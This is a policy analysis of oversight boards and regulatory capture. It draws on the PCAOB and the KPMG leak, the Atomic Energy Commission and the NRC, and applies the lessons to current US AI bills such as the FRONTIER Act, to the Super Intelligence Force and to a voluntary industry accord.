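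| Job talks | They must disclose the prospective employer and withdraw from matters directly affecting it | Negotiating with an audit firm while still at the PCAOB |
| After leaving | They may not represent anyone before the PCAOB for one year, or ever on a specific case they worked on | Joining an audit firm immediately |
| Exceptions | The PCAOB must publish any waiver it grants | Withholding private details |

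Members' disclosures of their shareholdings are public, while those of professional staff are confidential. The code does not require anyone to publish a record of meetings with audit firms.

A ban on holdings blocks one way of paying a member, and a cooling-off period is meant to weaken another, the promise of a job. But the PCAOB's one-year bar covers only "practice", which means representing someone or trying to exert influence on their behalf, and the code expressly excludes ordinary audit work. An inspector can leave the PCAOB and start work the next day as an auditor at a firm it inspects. Congress capped the bar on practice by former staff at one year, so the PCAOB could not lengthen it alone.

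### The leak to KPMG

PCAOB inspectors found deficiencies in nearly half of the audits they examined in 2013 at KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms. In 2015 KPMG hired Brian Sweet, an associate director in the PCAOB's inspections group. According to the SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018), Sweet downloaded confidential material before he left the PCAOB and told his new supervisors which KPMG clients it planned to inspect that year.

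The SEC alleged that Sweet then obtained more material through Cynthia Holder, a PCAOB inspector who later followed him to KPMG. After she moved, a third PCAOB employee, Jeffrey Wada, allegedly leaked inspection plans to her while seeking a job at the firm. Sweet, Holder and senior KPMG partners reviewed the files of at least seven bank audits to reduce the chance that inspectors would find faults. The SEC order against Sweet found that the scheme came to light in early 2017, before it affected that year's inspections.

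KPMG admitted the facts in 2019 and agreed to pay $50 million, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). It had to hire an independent consultant to review its ethics controls. The settlement also covered KPMG auditors' sharing of answers to training exams. Thomson Reuters' *To Send a Message, PCAOB Fines Former KPMG Vice Chair $100,000* reports that the former KPMG partners and PCAOB officials directly involved in the leak received fines or jail terms.

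In April 2022 the PCAOB (2022) fined KPMG's former head of audit, Scott Marcello, $100,000 for failing to supervise the people involved, its largest penalty against an individual in a settled case. The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight points out in *Financial Regulator Flexes Its Weakness* that this was also the first time the PCAOB had punished anyone for poor supervision, about 20 years after Congress gave it that power.

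After discovering the leak, the PCAOB imposed a one-year ban on senior staff seeking jobs with the firms they inspect. By January 2018 a new chair was reviewing the ban (Haggerty, 2018, *PCAOB imposes one-year revolving door ban after alleged KPMG leak*). Such a ban would have made Sweet's material a year old by the time he reached KPMG. It would have done less to deter someone who leaked while still employed and was willing to wait a year for the job. The leaks already violated the PCAOB's confidentiality rule, so it also needed ways to enforce the rule, such as showing inspectors only the plans they need and recording who opens the full list.

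### A new board in 2026

Conflict rules did not protect the PCAOB's members from the SEC, which oversees the board. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). That July, the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, forced out the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB names new acting director of enforcement*. The SEC eventually replaced all but one of the members. It also approved a 2026 budget of $362.1 million, 9.4 per cent less than the year before. The budget cut the chair's pay by 52 per cent and the other members' pay by 42 per cent.

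The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, retired from the audit firm EY in 2019 after forty years there, according to the SEC (2026). That was long enough ago to satisfy the statute and to exempt him from the ethics code's automatic first-year ban on decisions about a former employer, but the general duty to withdraw from conflicts still applied. A chair who has spent a long career at one firm learns how audits go wrong, but may also absorb the shared outlook that Kwak calls cultural capture.

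The new board's early decisions are hard to interpret. In spring 2026 Logothetis asked staff to seek views on which parts of a new quality-control standard might be unnecessary (Mondaq, *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities*, 2026). In August the PCAOB planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026). But in November it created five specialist enforcement units (Prickett, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*, 2026). It had also just won a federal court case arising from its disciplinary proceedings against two auditors (Plotnick, *The Future Of PCAOB Enforcement After Post-Jarkesy Win*, 2026).

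Atkins defended the smaller budget as a check on burdens the PCAOB might place on businesses. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, calling these changes industry capture would require showing that audit firms caused them and that they harmed the public. The changes do show how far an overseer with power over appointments and money can redirect an agency without breaking any conflict rule.

### Votes, reasons and review dates

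Outsiders may be unable to tell whether improved inspection results reflect better audits or more lenient inspections. CLS Blue Sky Blog asks whether the largest firms' results are too good to be true, but says any answer is speculative because the PCAOB's internal processes are not public. Publishing votes, dissents and records of contacts would give outsiders more evidence.

One drawback of publishing votes is that someone who bribes a member can check how the member voted. If a firm offers a member a job in return for a vote, a secret ballot lets the member accept the offer, vote honestly and blame the result on colleagues. Requiring written reasons reduces the risk of bribery when votes are public, because a member who votes for a weak case must defend it publicly.

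Open meetings can also lead members to agree on a decision in private beforehand and then read out prepared statements in public. A board could instead deliberate in private but publish its decision, any dissents and a log of members' meetings with interested parties. This would protect frank discussion while showing who had access to the members.

Courts can review a decision only if the board gives reasons for it. The Financial Stability Oversight Council lost the MetLife case because a judge found its reasoning inadequate. But a firm facing a penalty is much more likely to sue than an investor who never learns that a board dropped a case, so the threat of lawsuits can make a board too lenient. The SEC's power to increase a PCAOB penalty partly corrects this, though only when the PCAOB has imposed one.

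A fixed review date forces a legislature to reconsider a board, and again it matters what happens if legislators don't act. The PCAOB lasts until Congress dissolves it, so the Senate was able to save it in 2025 by dropping one provision. If its authority had been due to expire that year, the House could have ended it by refusing to renew it. Congress could avoid this risk by requiring a public evaluation every five years but letting the board continue if legislators do nothing.

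### Public seats at the brokerage regulator

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates American brokerage firms. The industry funds it and the SEC supervises it, and some people want to copy this arrangement for frontier AI. The industry also has seats on FINRA's board, but public governors must outnumber industry representatives, according to Nguyen and colleagues. They also describe a worry about "composition drift", in which public governors' conflicts of interest shift over time and move the board away from public priorities.

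On a hypothetical board of 12 public and 10 industry governors, if one public governor comes to side with the industry, the vote ties 11 to 11. If just two do, the industry wins 12 to 10, although the board still has a public majority on paper. With 15 public and 7 industry governors, the industry would need five converts to win, but fewer members would know the business from inside.

A board that checks for conflicts only at appointment would miss a governor who later starts advising a bank or hoping to join one. Annual certifications and disclosures, like the PCAOB's, would be more likely to reveal the advisory work, but they would not reveal the governor's hope of a job. A term limit would at least shorten the time in which loyalties can shift.

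Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding with the way issuers of securities paid the agencies that rated them, which damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison is strongest where a firm can choose its evaluator or withhold payment. A compulsory fee removes both threats, but firms can still lobby for a smaller one.

### Bagley's investigator of capture

An industry can capture even a well-designed agency, and legislators win few votes by reforming agencies. In *Agency Hygiene*, Bagley (2010) proposed that Congress create a body to investigate capture across the federal government. It would examine what an industry did to influence an agency, including meetings, political donations and job offers, and what the agency then did or failed to do. It would have to judge whether the agency would have carried out its duties more vigorously without that pressure.

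Bagley uses the federal pipeline safety agency to show how hard it is to tell whether an agency has been captured. The agency's diligence came into question after a gas explosion killed seven people in California in 2010. Industry might have captured the agency, but it might instead have lacked money, legal authority or competent staff. Industry might also have captured the state agencies that inspect many pipelines. Or perhaps preventing every explosion would have cost too much.

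Existing investigators do only part of this work. GAO usually acts at the request of congressional committees, whose members may be helping the industry. Inspectors general know their agencies well but concentrate on fraud and waste, and rarely ask whether an industry has shaped policy. The body Bagley proposed would borrow agency staff for their technical knowledge and work with inspectors general. He thought it would be hard to capture because it would deal with so many industries.

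To stop politicians from ignoring the reports, Congress could require its committees to hold public hearings on them and the executive branch to answer them. Bagley also floated a stronger rule, under which the body's proposed reforms would take effect unless Congress formally objected. He cited a commission in the 2010 health law whose proposals to cut Medicare spending were to take effect unless Congress enacted equal savings. No president ever filled the commission's seats, and Congress abolished it in 2018.

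The stronger rule could also give a president a lot of power. Because the Supreme Court rejected the legislative veto in 1983, Congress would probably have to object by passing a law, which the President could veto. A reform could then survive even if majorities in both houses opposed it. Bagley himself expected a constitutional challenge and thought it too hasty to adopt the rule before seeing how politicians responded to ordinary reports.

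He wanted to place the body in the White House, probably within OMB, so that its findings would attract attention. He acknowledged that a president could block investigations that might embarrass allies, but argued that a hostile president would ignore the body wherever it was. His argument does not address the risk that a president might use the body to accuse an agency of capture as a pretext for replacing its leaders.

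### Two overseers for one agency

The KPMG case shows one advantage of overlapping overseers. Because the suspects included PCAOB staff, the PCAOB could not credibly have handled the case alone. The SEC and federal prosecutors acted first, and the PCAOB later punished the supervisor.

A second overseer can also have powers that the first one lacks. In March 2026 the SEC was recruiting managers for a new group to investigate auditors, which the PCAOB's enforcement division already does. The PCAOB must keep its cases confidential until it reaches a settlement or final decision, but the SEC does not have the same restriction. According to National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026), the SEC's chief accountant said that audit firms try to "slow roll" PCAOB cases, so that the public learns of them only years later. The article suggests that the SEC may be taking over as the main enforcer,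 although the SEC has not said so.

Rivalry between overseers makes collusion harder, as Laffont and Martimort found, but each may also leave the work to the other. Suppose one overseer working alone catches 60 per cent of violations. Two that each independently catch 60 per cent would together catch 84 per cent (1 − 0.4²). But if each relaxes because it expects the other to act, and catches only 30 per cent, together they would catch 51 per cent (1 − 0.7²). Two overseers do better than one only if each still catches more than about 37 per cent.

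Congress could name a lead investigator for each type of case and require it to tell the other overseer which cases it has declined. Firms would then face fewer duplicate investigations, and neither overseer could assume that the other was handling a case.

### What strict rules cost

Strict conflict rules shrink the pool of experts. In November 2019, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) examined LinkedIn profiles and found more than 340 PCAOB employees who had worked for one of the four largest audit firms, equal to over 40 per cent of the PCAOB's budgeted staff of 838 (*How Accountants Took Washington’s Revolving Door to a Criminal Extreme*). POGO sees this as a sign that the regulator is too close to the industry. But many people learn to audit large companies at these firms, so a ban on hiring from them would remove much of the PCAOB's expertise along with the conflicts.

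Cooling-off periods can also cost staff money. An inspector might plan to serve for four years and then join a firm for $400,000 a year. If a one-year ban means taking a $200,000 job first, the inspector loses $200,000, or $50,000 for each year of service. The board can raise salaries to compensate, pay former staff during the ban, or accept that some good candidates will not apply. It can also limit the ban to senior staff, as the PCAOB did after the leak, but then it must keep sensitive plans away from other staff.

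The benefit of a long ban is harder to estimate, because studies of patent examiners and SEC lawyers reach different conclusions about whether the prospect of a later job makes officials lenient. Atkins praised the PCAOB's new members for accepting salaries closer to "the ethos of public service", but lower pay makes a later job in the industry more tempting and so may weaken a ban.

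## The Atomic Energy Commission and its congressional overseers

Conflict-of-interest rules can stop overseers from taking favours, but they do little when overseers already share the agency's goals. From 1946 to 1977, a committee of Congress had unusually strong powers over the secret American nuclear programme, and it mostly used them to expand the programme and speed it up.

### The design of 1946

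The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put the US atomic programme under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The President appointed its five members with the Senate's consent and could dismiss them only for cause. The AEC owned all the country's fissionable material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and every plant that could make enough for a bomb. It also wrote the safety standards for producing and using that material, so it regulated its own work.

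The 1946 law kept private companies out of nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let them in and required the AEC both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from its hazards. In their official history, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, Walker and Wellock (2010) conclude that one agency could not make weapons, promote civilian power and regulate its safety without conflict. In their view, the AEC put weapons and promotion ahead of safety and gradually lost the public's trust as a result.

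Three other bodies advised or watched the AEC.

| Body | Members | Powers in 1946 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Advisory Committee | Nine civilians whom the President chose for six-year terms | Advise the AEC on science and technology | It could not delay a decision or appeal against one |
| Military Liaison Committee | Representatives of the War and Navy Departments | See all the AEC's military business and start an appeal to the President | The Secretary of War or of the Navy had to take up the appeal |
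| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | Nine senators and nine representatives | Summon witnesses, handle all atomic bills and be kept "fully and currently informed" | The AEC did not yet need regular authorisation for its programmes |

### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The General Advisory Committee had expertise but could not make anyone follow its advice. In 1949, under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, it opposed building the hydrogen bomb, according to Fandom's *United States Atomic Energy Commission*. President Truman went ahead anyway. An archived Wikipedia article, *United States Atomic Energy Commission*, dates the first test of a hydrogen device to 1 November 1952.

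The 1946 law let the military committee ask a service secretary to take a dispute like this with the AEC to the President, but it gave the scientists no such right. The Joint Committee could have argued their case, but it wanted the bomb. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 report on the Joint Committee's history, quotes a 1962 article that lists the decision to develop the bomb among the achievements credited to the Committee.

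Truman may have been right to worry about falling behind, since the Soviet Union had detonated its own hydrogen device by the end of 1953, so his decision is not evidence of capture. But the objections came from advisers who had no way to delay the project, rather than from the overseers who did.

### How the Joint Committee gained control

The Joint Committee was relatively passive until 1949, according to Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, whose 1961 study the Congressional Research Service relies on heavily. The British magazine The Spectator wrote in 1967 that the committee took three years to become informed and influential, despite its strong legal powers.

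The Committee then gained control step by step. From 1951 the AEC had to show the Committee any plan to exchange restricted data with another country and then wait 30 days, which gave the Committee time to block it. Congress later applied similar rules to other decisions, such as long-term electricity contracts. In 1954 it also required the Defense Department to keep the Committee informed about atomic matters, and made the AEC seek authorisation for new construction. By 1963 all the AEC's activities needed authorisation through bills that the Committee wrote.

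The Committee had about 20 staff, while a 1946 law limited most other committees to ten. Its senators held the hearings on nominees to the AEC. When Lewis Strauss left as the AEC's chairman in 1958, the senators agreed to confirm his successor, John McCone, only after he assured them that he shared the Committee's view of how to run the agency. McCone later sided with the Committee even against the President's budget policies.

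The Committee rarely had to block anything, because it usually took part in decisions before the AEC made them. In 1960 one of its members, Representative Craig Hosmer, complained that nobody was sure which policies the Committee should decide and which the AEC should. The Committee's early involvement gave it influence but made it a less independent critic, because people who help choose a programme are poorly placed to judge it afterwards.

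### Why the Committee pushed for expansion

The Committee often led the AEC, so "agency capture" does not quite describe their relationship. According to Green and Rosenthal, from late 1949 the Committee urged a "willing but cautious" AEC to expand. The Committee also refused budget ceilings that ruled out projects it wanted. According to Power Magazine, the AEC in turn used the Committee as protection against the White House.

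Few members of Congress were in a position to object. Every atomic bill went to the Joint Committee, which sent the same report to both houses. Committee members also negotiated the compromise when the houses passed different versions, which happened with only four annual authorisation bills between 1958 and 1977. The House Appropriations Committee was more critical of the AEC. In the early years the Joint Committee generally defended the agency against it, and once kept the Senate in session until dawn to get a budget compromise the AEC could accept.

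Secrecy made it even harder for other legislators to disagree. The Joint Committee saw restricted data that other committees could not, and from 1954 it could classify information it produced. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years but learned how many nuclear weapons the military had, and where they were, only after he joined the Joint Committee in 1971. He was shocked by how closely the Joint Committee worked with the AEC and the Pentagon, and disturbed by the influence of Admiral Hyman Rickover, who wanted billions of dollars for nuclear-powered ships and submarines.

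Members also had local interests. Green and Rosenthal observed that each would try to make sure the AEC did not overlook their state or district when it awarded contracts. They counted 37 members between 1947 and 1960, of whom 15, about 40 per cent, came from the Mountain and Pacific regions, which contained fewer than a quarter of the states. A membership list that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy published in 1973 or 1974 includes legislators from New Mexico, Tennessee and Washington, which all had major nuclear sites. These interests gave members a reason to favour growth, but the list is not evidence that they changed any decision. Green and Rosenthal found that geography seldom divided the Committee.

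They thought the committee's "positive sense of mission" mattered more. Members believed in nuclear power and had specific projects they wanted built, much as the bank regulators Kwak describes shared the banks' outlook. Members had no term limit and could keep their other committee seats, so turnover was low. Representative Chet Holifield joined in 1946 and co-sponsored a bill in 1956 to build reactors faster. By the time of the list, he chaired the subcommittee on licensing and regulation.

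### Reactor safety

The AEC had to write safety rules for a technology that nobody fully understood. Little was known from experience, for example, about how radiation would affect the materials inside a reactor. Officials also feared that strict rules would drive companies away. In 1955 Commissioner Willard Libby warned that "unnecessary regulation" could prevent nuclear power from ever delivering its benefits.

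The AEC licensed reactors in two steps, which let construction begin while research continued. A company could start building once it had given "reasonable assurance" that the plant would be safe, and the AEC would settle the remaining questions before the plant opened. But refusing an operating licence at that point could leave the company with an expensive plant it could not use, which gave the AEC a reason to approve the plant.

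In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a type that produces more fuel than it consumes, on Lake Erie in Michigan. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts had reservations, but the AEC granted a construction permit. The permit caused a bitter dispute between the AEC and the Joint Committee.

The dispute is evidence that the Committee could challenge the AEC over safety, but its concern for safety is hard to separate from its other motives. Its chairman, Clinton Anderson, was feuding with Strauss, and its Democratic majority wanted the government to play a larger part in building reactors. That year Holifield and Senator Albert Gore introduced their bill, which would have required the AEC to build six pilot plants of different designs at "the maximum possible rate". The bill narrowly failed, but Walker and Wellock write that the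 Committee's impatience put great pressure on the AEC to show results.

The Committee also depended on the AEC to answer the agency's critics. After testifying at the 1967 hearings on reactor licensing, Elizabeth Hogan wrote to the Committee, which sent her letter to the AEC's chairman for comment (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1967). The request was reasonable, but unless the Committee also asked independent experts, it would hear only the agency's assessment of her claims.

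Critics had more success outside Congress. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's environmental assessments of new plants were too limited, according to a chronology by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's regulatory work. Unlike Congress, the court did not rely on the Joint Committee to bring it a case. In January 1972 the AEC opened hearings on emergency cooling systems, which keep a reactor from overheating if it loses its normal coolant. These became one of the longest rulemaking hearings in American history.

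### Was the Committee an effective check?

Many people have seen the Committee as a model of strong oversight. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission suggested that Congress could copy it to supervise the intelligence agencies. When Senator Mansfield made a similar proposal decades earlier, the CIA paper *The Precedent of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* objected that so much control over an agency's programmes would be "almost unworkable" for intelligence. This objection is some evidence that the Committee did not simply do what its agency wanted.

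The Committee also fought the executive branch for information. When Strauss withheld some because he considered his advice to President Eisenhower confidential, Anderson led the opposition to him. The Committee's enthusiasm for nuclear power was not unusual. By 1954 there was a broad political consensus that civilian nuclear power was a vital national goal, mainly because leaders wanted to stay ahead of other countries, especially the Soviet Union. On this reading, the Committee's elected members were carrying out a policy that the public supported.

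This defence is convincing for much of the 1950s. Capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense would be hard to prove when both parties wanted reactors. But the consensus formed while most legislators knew little about the programme, and the Committee settled many important questions privately with the executive branch.

The defence is weaker for the early 1970s, when more people worried about reactor safety and nuclear proliferation. The Committee's power over a president also let it defeat officials who wanted to spend less or build more slowly, but did not make the AEC more careful. Green and Rosenthal thought that without the Committee the country would almost certainly have invested substantially less in atomic energy.

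### The split of 1974 and the end of the Committee

By the early 1970s some of the Committee's members had doubts about nuclear power, and the Committee lost influence once it was divided. In 1973 the AEC's new chair, Dixie Lee Ray, reorganised the agency's staff without the approval the Committee had always demanded. Some members objected, others admired her for it, and the reorganisation went ahead.

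President Ford signed the law that broke up the AEC on 11 October 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over its work in January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The NRC became the regulator, while the other agency inherited the AEC's research laboratories and became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

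Congress dismantled the Joint Committee more gradually. In October 1974 the House told another committee to review civilian nuclear programmes as well, which weakened the Joint Committee's monopoly. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the Joint Committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". House Democrats stripped the Joint Committee of its powers in January 1977, and Congress abolished it that August.

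After the split, the officials who licensed reactors no longer had a legal duty to make the industry grow. NRC (2014) credits the change with "ensuring credible oversight", though the agency is judging its own record. The reform did not separate the two roles at the weapons plants, where the Energy Department still regulates the safety of its own operations. It also brought few new people to the top of the NRC. Four of the first five commissioners had experience at the AEC, according to *The transformation of the NRC* (Geiger, 2026).

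### Criticism of the new regulator

Critics have long complained that the NRC moves too slowly. Licensing slowed after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor, and in 1981 President Reagan replaced the NRC's chairman, which observers saw as a reaction to the delays. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, traces five decades of attempts to reform the agency and recommends targeted changes.

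In 2024 Congress directed the NRC to facilitate the deployment of civilian nuclear technology while continuing to protect the public. This partly restored the combined duty to promote and regulate nuclear power that Congress had ended in 1974. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations within 18 months. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, the first sitting commissioner a president had removed. The current chairman, Ho Nieh, says the NRC "will not be an impediment to nuclear deployment".

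Three of the five members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) have worked in the nuclear industry, compared with about a fifth of all commissioners since 1975. Nieh and another commissioner were vice presidents for regulatory affairs at nuclear companies. People who fear industry capture can cite these backgrounds, but Nieh also spent more than 20 years at the NRC, and Geiger points out that nobody has established a link between commissioners' backgrounds and their performance.

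Nieh denies that enabling nuclear power means compromising on safety, and some old rules may well have added cost without reducing risk. To judge that, the NRC needs people who can check companies' claims about new designs. In 2025 it lost more than 500 of its roughly 2,800 staff, including many of its most senior technical experts.

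## Boards in current plans for AI regulation in the United States and the European Union

Neither the leading AI bills in Congress nor the European Union's AI Act would create a board that can overrule the AI regulator. The American bills give most of the power to one official or an existing agency, and the European board can only advise. Courts, deadlines and state officials would still limit some of these regulators, but mostly when a regulator does too much, and few of the plans deal with one that does too little.

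### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump's Super Intelligence Force resembles a coordination board, because many of its members run federal agencies. Early news reports disagreed about who led it. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) named two heads: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) named only Clayton as leader and listed Ferguson among the others. Later reports of the group's charter support Fortune's account. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Clayton as the chair and Ferguson as one of three vice chairs. The other two are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office.

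The accounts also differ on the other members, mainly because some lists are shorter. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The fullest list, from the Wall Street Journal as relayed in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, also includes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the President's chief of staff, Susie Wiles. David Sacks, Trump's previous AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government.

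The group reports to Trump and to Wiles, who is herself a member. Except for Vance, Trump can dismiss every official on the list, including Ferguson since *Slaughter*. The members know a lot about defence, finance and intelligence, but they are badly placed to contradict the President.

The Force has 120 days to report on AI risks, standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the possible harm from overregulation. That gives it until 1 February 2027, counting from the announcement on 4 October, though it may continue for longer or hand its work to an agency. Under its charter, the Force will reportedly consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. If Congress adopted such a rule, a future overseer would have a source of information that companies could not withdraw. However, officials told the Journal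 that the Force would leave industry mainly responsible for managing AI risks.

The Justice Department has set up a companion group under Attorney General Todd Blanche. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*, prosecutors should notify this group, when it asks, at the start of an AI investigation and again before they bring charges or settle. This could stop two offices from duplicating a case, but it could also let political appointees learn of a case against an AI company early enough to interfere. Prosecutors can skip the notice in an emergency, but a published log of the group's contacts with companies would be a better safeguard.

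### The FRONTIER Act

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes a future regulator in much more detail. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with two more sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write rules for AI companies and license private organisations to assess them. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote, and could normally dismiss them too, because whoever appoints an American official can generally remove them.

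Earlier proposals also put a single official in charge. S. 5616, a Senate bill of December 2024, would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by an under secretary, but it expired when that Congress ended a few weeks later. The same year, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, drafted a model law under which one administrator would run a new agency that licensed the riskiest systems.

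Under the FRONTIER Act, the licensed assessors would be the most independent part of the system, but they would check companies, not the Under Secretary. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a company would have to hire an assessor if, over three years, it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The assessor could see the company's unredacted records at any time. It would judge whether the company's safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its risk of catastrophe. Two honest assessors could disagree on this because they value the benefits very differently.

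A company would choose its own assessor, so an assessor that reports a fault may lose a client. To offset this, the bill would require the Under Secretary to revoke an assessor's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The assessor would keep its licence if it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the company failed to carry out.

How well this works depends on how many clients an assessor has. Suppose each client pays $4 million a year, and reporting a serious fault carries a 50 per cent chance of losing that client. Reporting then costs the assessor $2 million on average. An assessor with five clients would lose $20 million a year if it were caught hiding the fault and lost its licence, so it does better to report whenever the chance of being caught is above 10 per cent. An assessor with one client would lose only $4 million,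 so it does better to stay silent unless that chance is above 50 per cent. Few companies spend $10 billion on AI in three years, so most assessors would probably have few clients. Congress could have the Under Secretary assign assessors to companies, but the assessors would then depend on the Under Secretary for work.

GAO would have to report each year on whether the assessors were still independent of the AI industry. These reports could alert Congress if the industry captured the assessors, but they would not cover the Under Secretary's own decisions.

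One of those decisions, raising the thresholds for coverage, deserves a check. The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Under Secretary could raise this threshold and those for revenue and spending, but could not lower any of them. If better methods let a company train a dangerous model with less computing power than the threshold, the Under Secretary could not extend the law to cover it. But a captured Under Secretary could exempt companies by raising the thresholds. An increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication, which gives opponents time to sue or to persuade Congress to stop it. A board that could veto only these increases would provide that check without slowing any decision to restrict a model.

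The Commerce Secretary would have the power to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, so the Secretary could restrict a model for up to 135 days before needing a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive a copy of each order.

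These rules protect companies from a Secretary who acts too readily, but there is much less protection if the Secretary fails to act. An assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but the model can stay in use while the Secretary considers the matter. Congress could require the Secretary to answer each referral in writing within a few days, much as the Energy Secretary must answer the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board.

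The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That conflicts with the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let Homeland Security order a shutdown. If Congress wants to pass both bills, it will have to decide which department is in charge. Giving one department sole authority would avoid the risk that each waits for the other, but nobody else in the federal government could act if that department failed to.

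State attorneys general, whom the President cannot dismiss, offer the best protection against an inactive federal regulator. They could choose to receive companies' incident reports and could sue companies for up to $1 million per violation per day. But the July version of the bill would stop states from imposing their own rules on catastrophic AI risk in the areas it covers, such as audits and incident reports. If the federal rules in those areas were weak, states could enforce them but could not add stronger ones.

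### The earlier draft

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader draft from June, the House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). That draft gave the job of licensing assessors to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a body in the Commerce Department, and also directed the Center to speed up the secure adoption of AI. The Atomic Energy Commission similarly had to both regulate and promote nuclear power, and it put promotion ahead of safety.

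The Center would have received $100 million a year from Congress. It would also have had a secure source of income, because it could charge fees to assessors and large AI companies and spend the money without further approval. But it would have closed after three years unless Congress renewed it, so its opponents could have ended it just by blocking the renewal.

The draft also barred federal, state and local bodies from regulating an AI company using information that the company had given the Center. This might have made companies more candid, but the Center could have learned of a danger and then been unable to use its best evidence.

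Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the sponsors split the 269-page draft because as many as eight House committees could have claimed jurisdiction over part of it. The House Science Committee approved most of the pieces in July. The FRONTIER Act went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. The split helped the less disputed parts advance but left the safety rules pending separately.

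### A pause and a deadline

Two other bills make opposite choices about what happens when the government is not ready. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate, H.R. 10538 in the House) would keep advanced AI development paused until its new agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. Anyone who wanted to prolong the pause could therefore try to obstruct the agency, for instance by opposing the confirmation of its head, while a president who wanted to end it sooner could appoint people willing to approve weak rules quickly.

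The new agency would have broad discretion. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The agency would supervise the destruction of such systems, and people who evaded the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether a particular system fits the definition. The bill's advisory board would be most useful in those disputes, but the agency could ignore its advice. Congress could at least require the agency to publish the advice and explain any decision to reject it.

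The American AI Security Act would let a company release its model if the government took too long. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, companies would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to powerful models before release, along with their safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, and could take 30 more, to look for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A company would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model.

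If companies may release a model that has not been reviewed within 60 days, the number of reviewers matters as much as their legal powers. Suppose the NSA can review one model at a time, each review takes 20 days, and five companies submit models on the same day. The NSA finishes three reviews within 60 days, and the other two companies may release their models unreviewed. If the law instead made companies wait for a review, the fifth would wait 100 days. An administration that disliked the reviews could weaken them by leaving posts empty, without repealing the law.

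The bill would go further than Trump's 2 June executive order. That order asked agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which companies could give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order ruled out compulsory licences.

Gottheimer and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors also disagree about who should do the testing. Gottheimer argues that outside testers can help companies but lack the staff and security clearances to replace government testers. But private assessors could reveal a mistake that an intelligence agency would keep secret. Neither bill gives an outside board the power to check the government's conclusion.

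### Plans that rely on the companies

The White House chose self-policing in September, when Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) lists its main elements as internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's own board. These could help directors learn about problems that managers would rather hide. But the accord creates no body to oversee a regulator, and a company that broke the accord by dismissing an inconvenient auditor would not be breaking the law.

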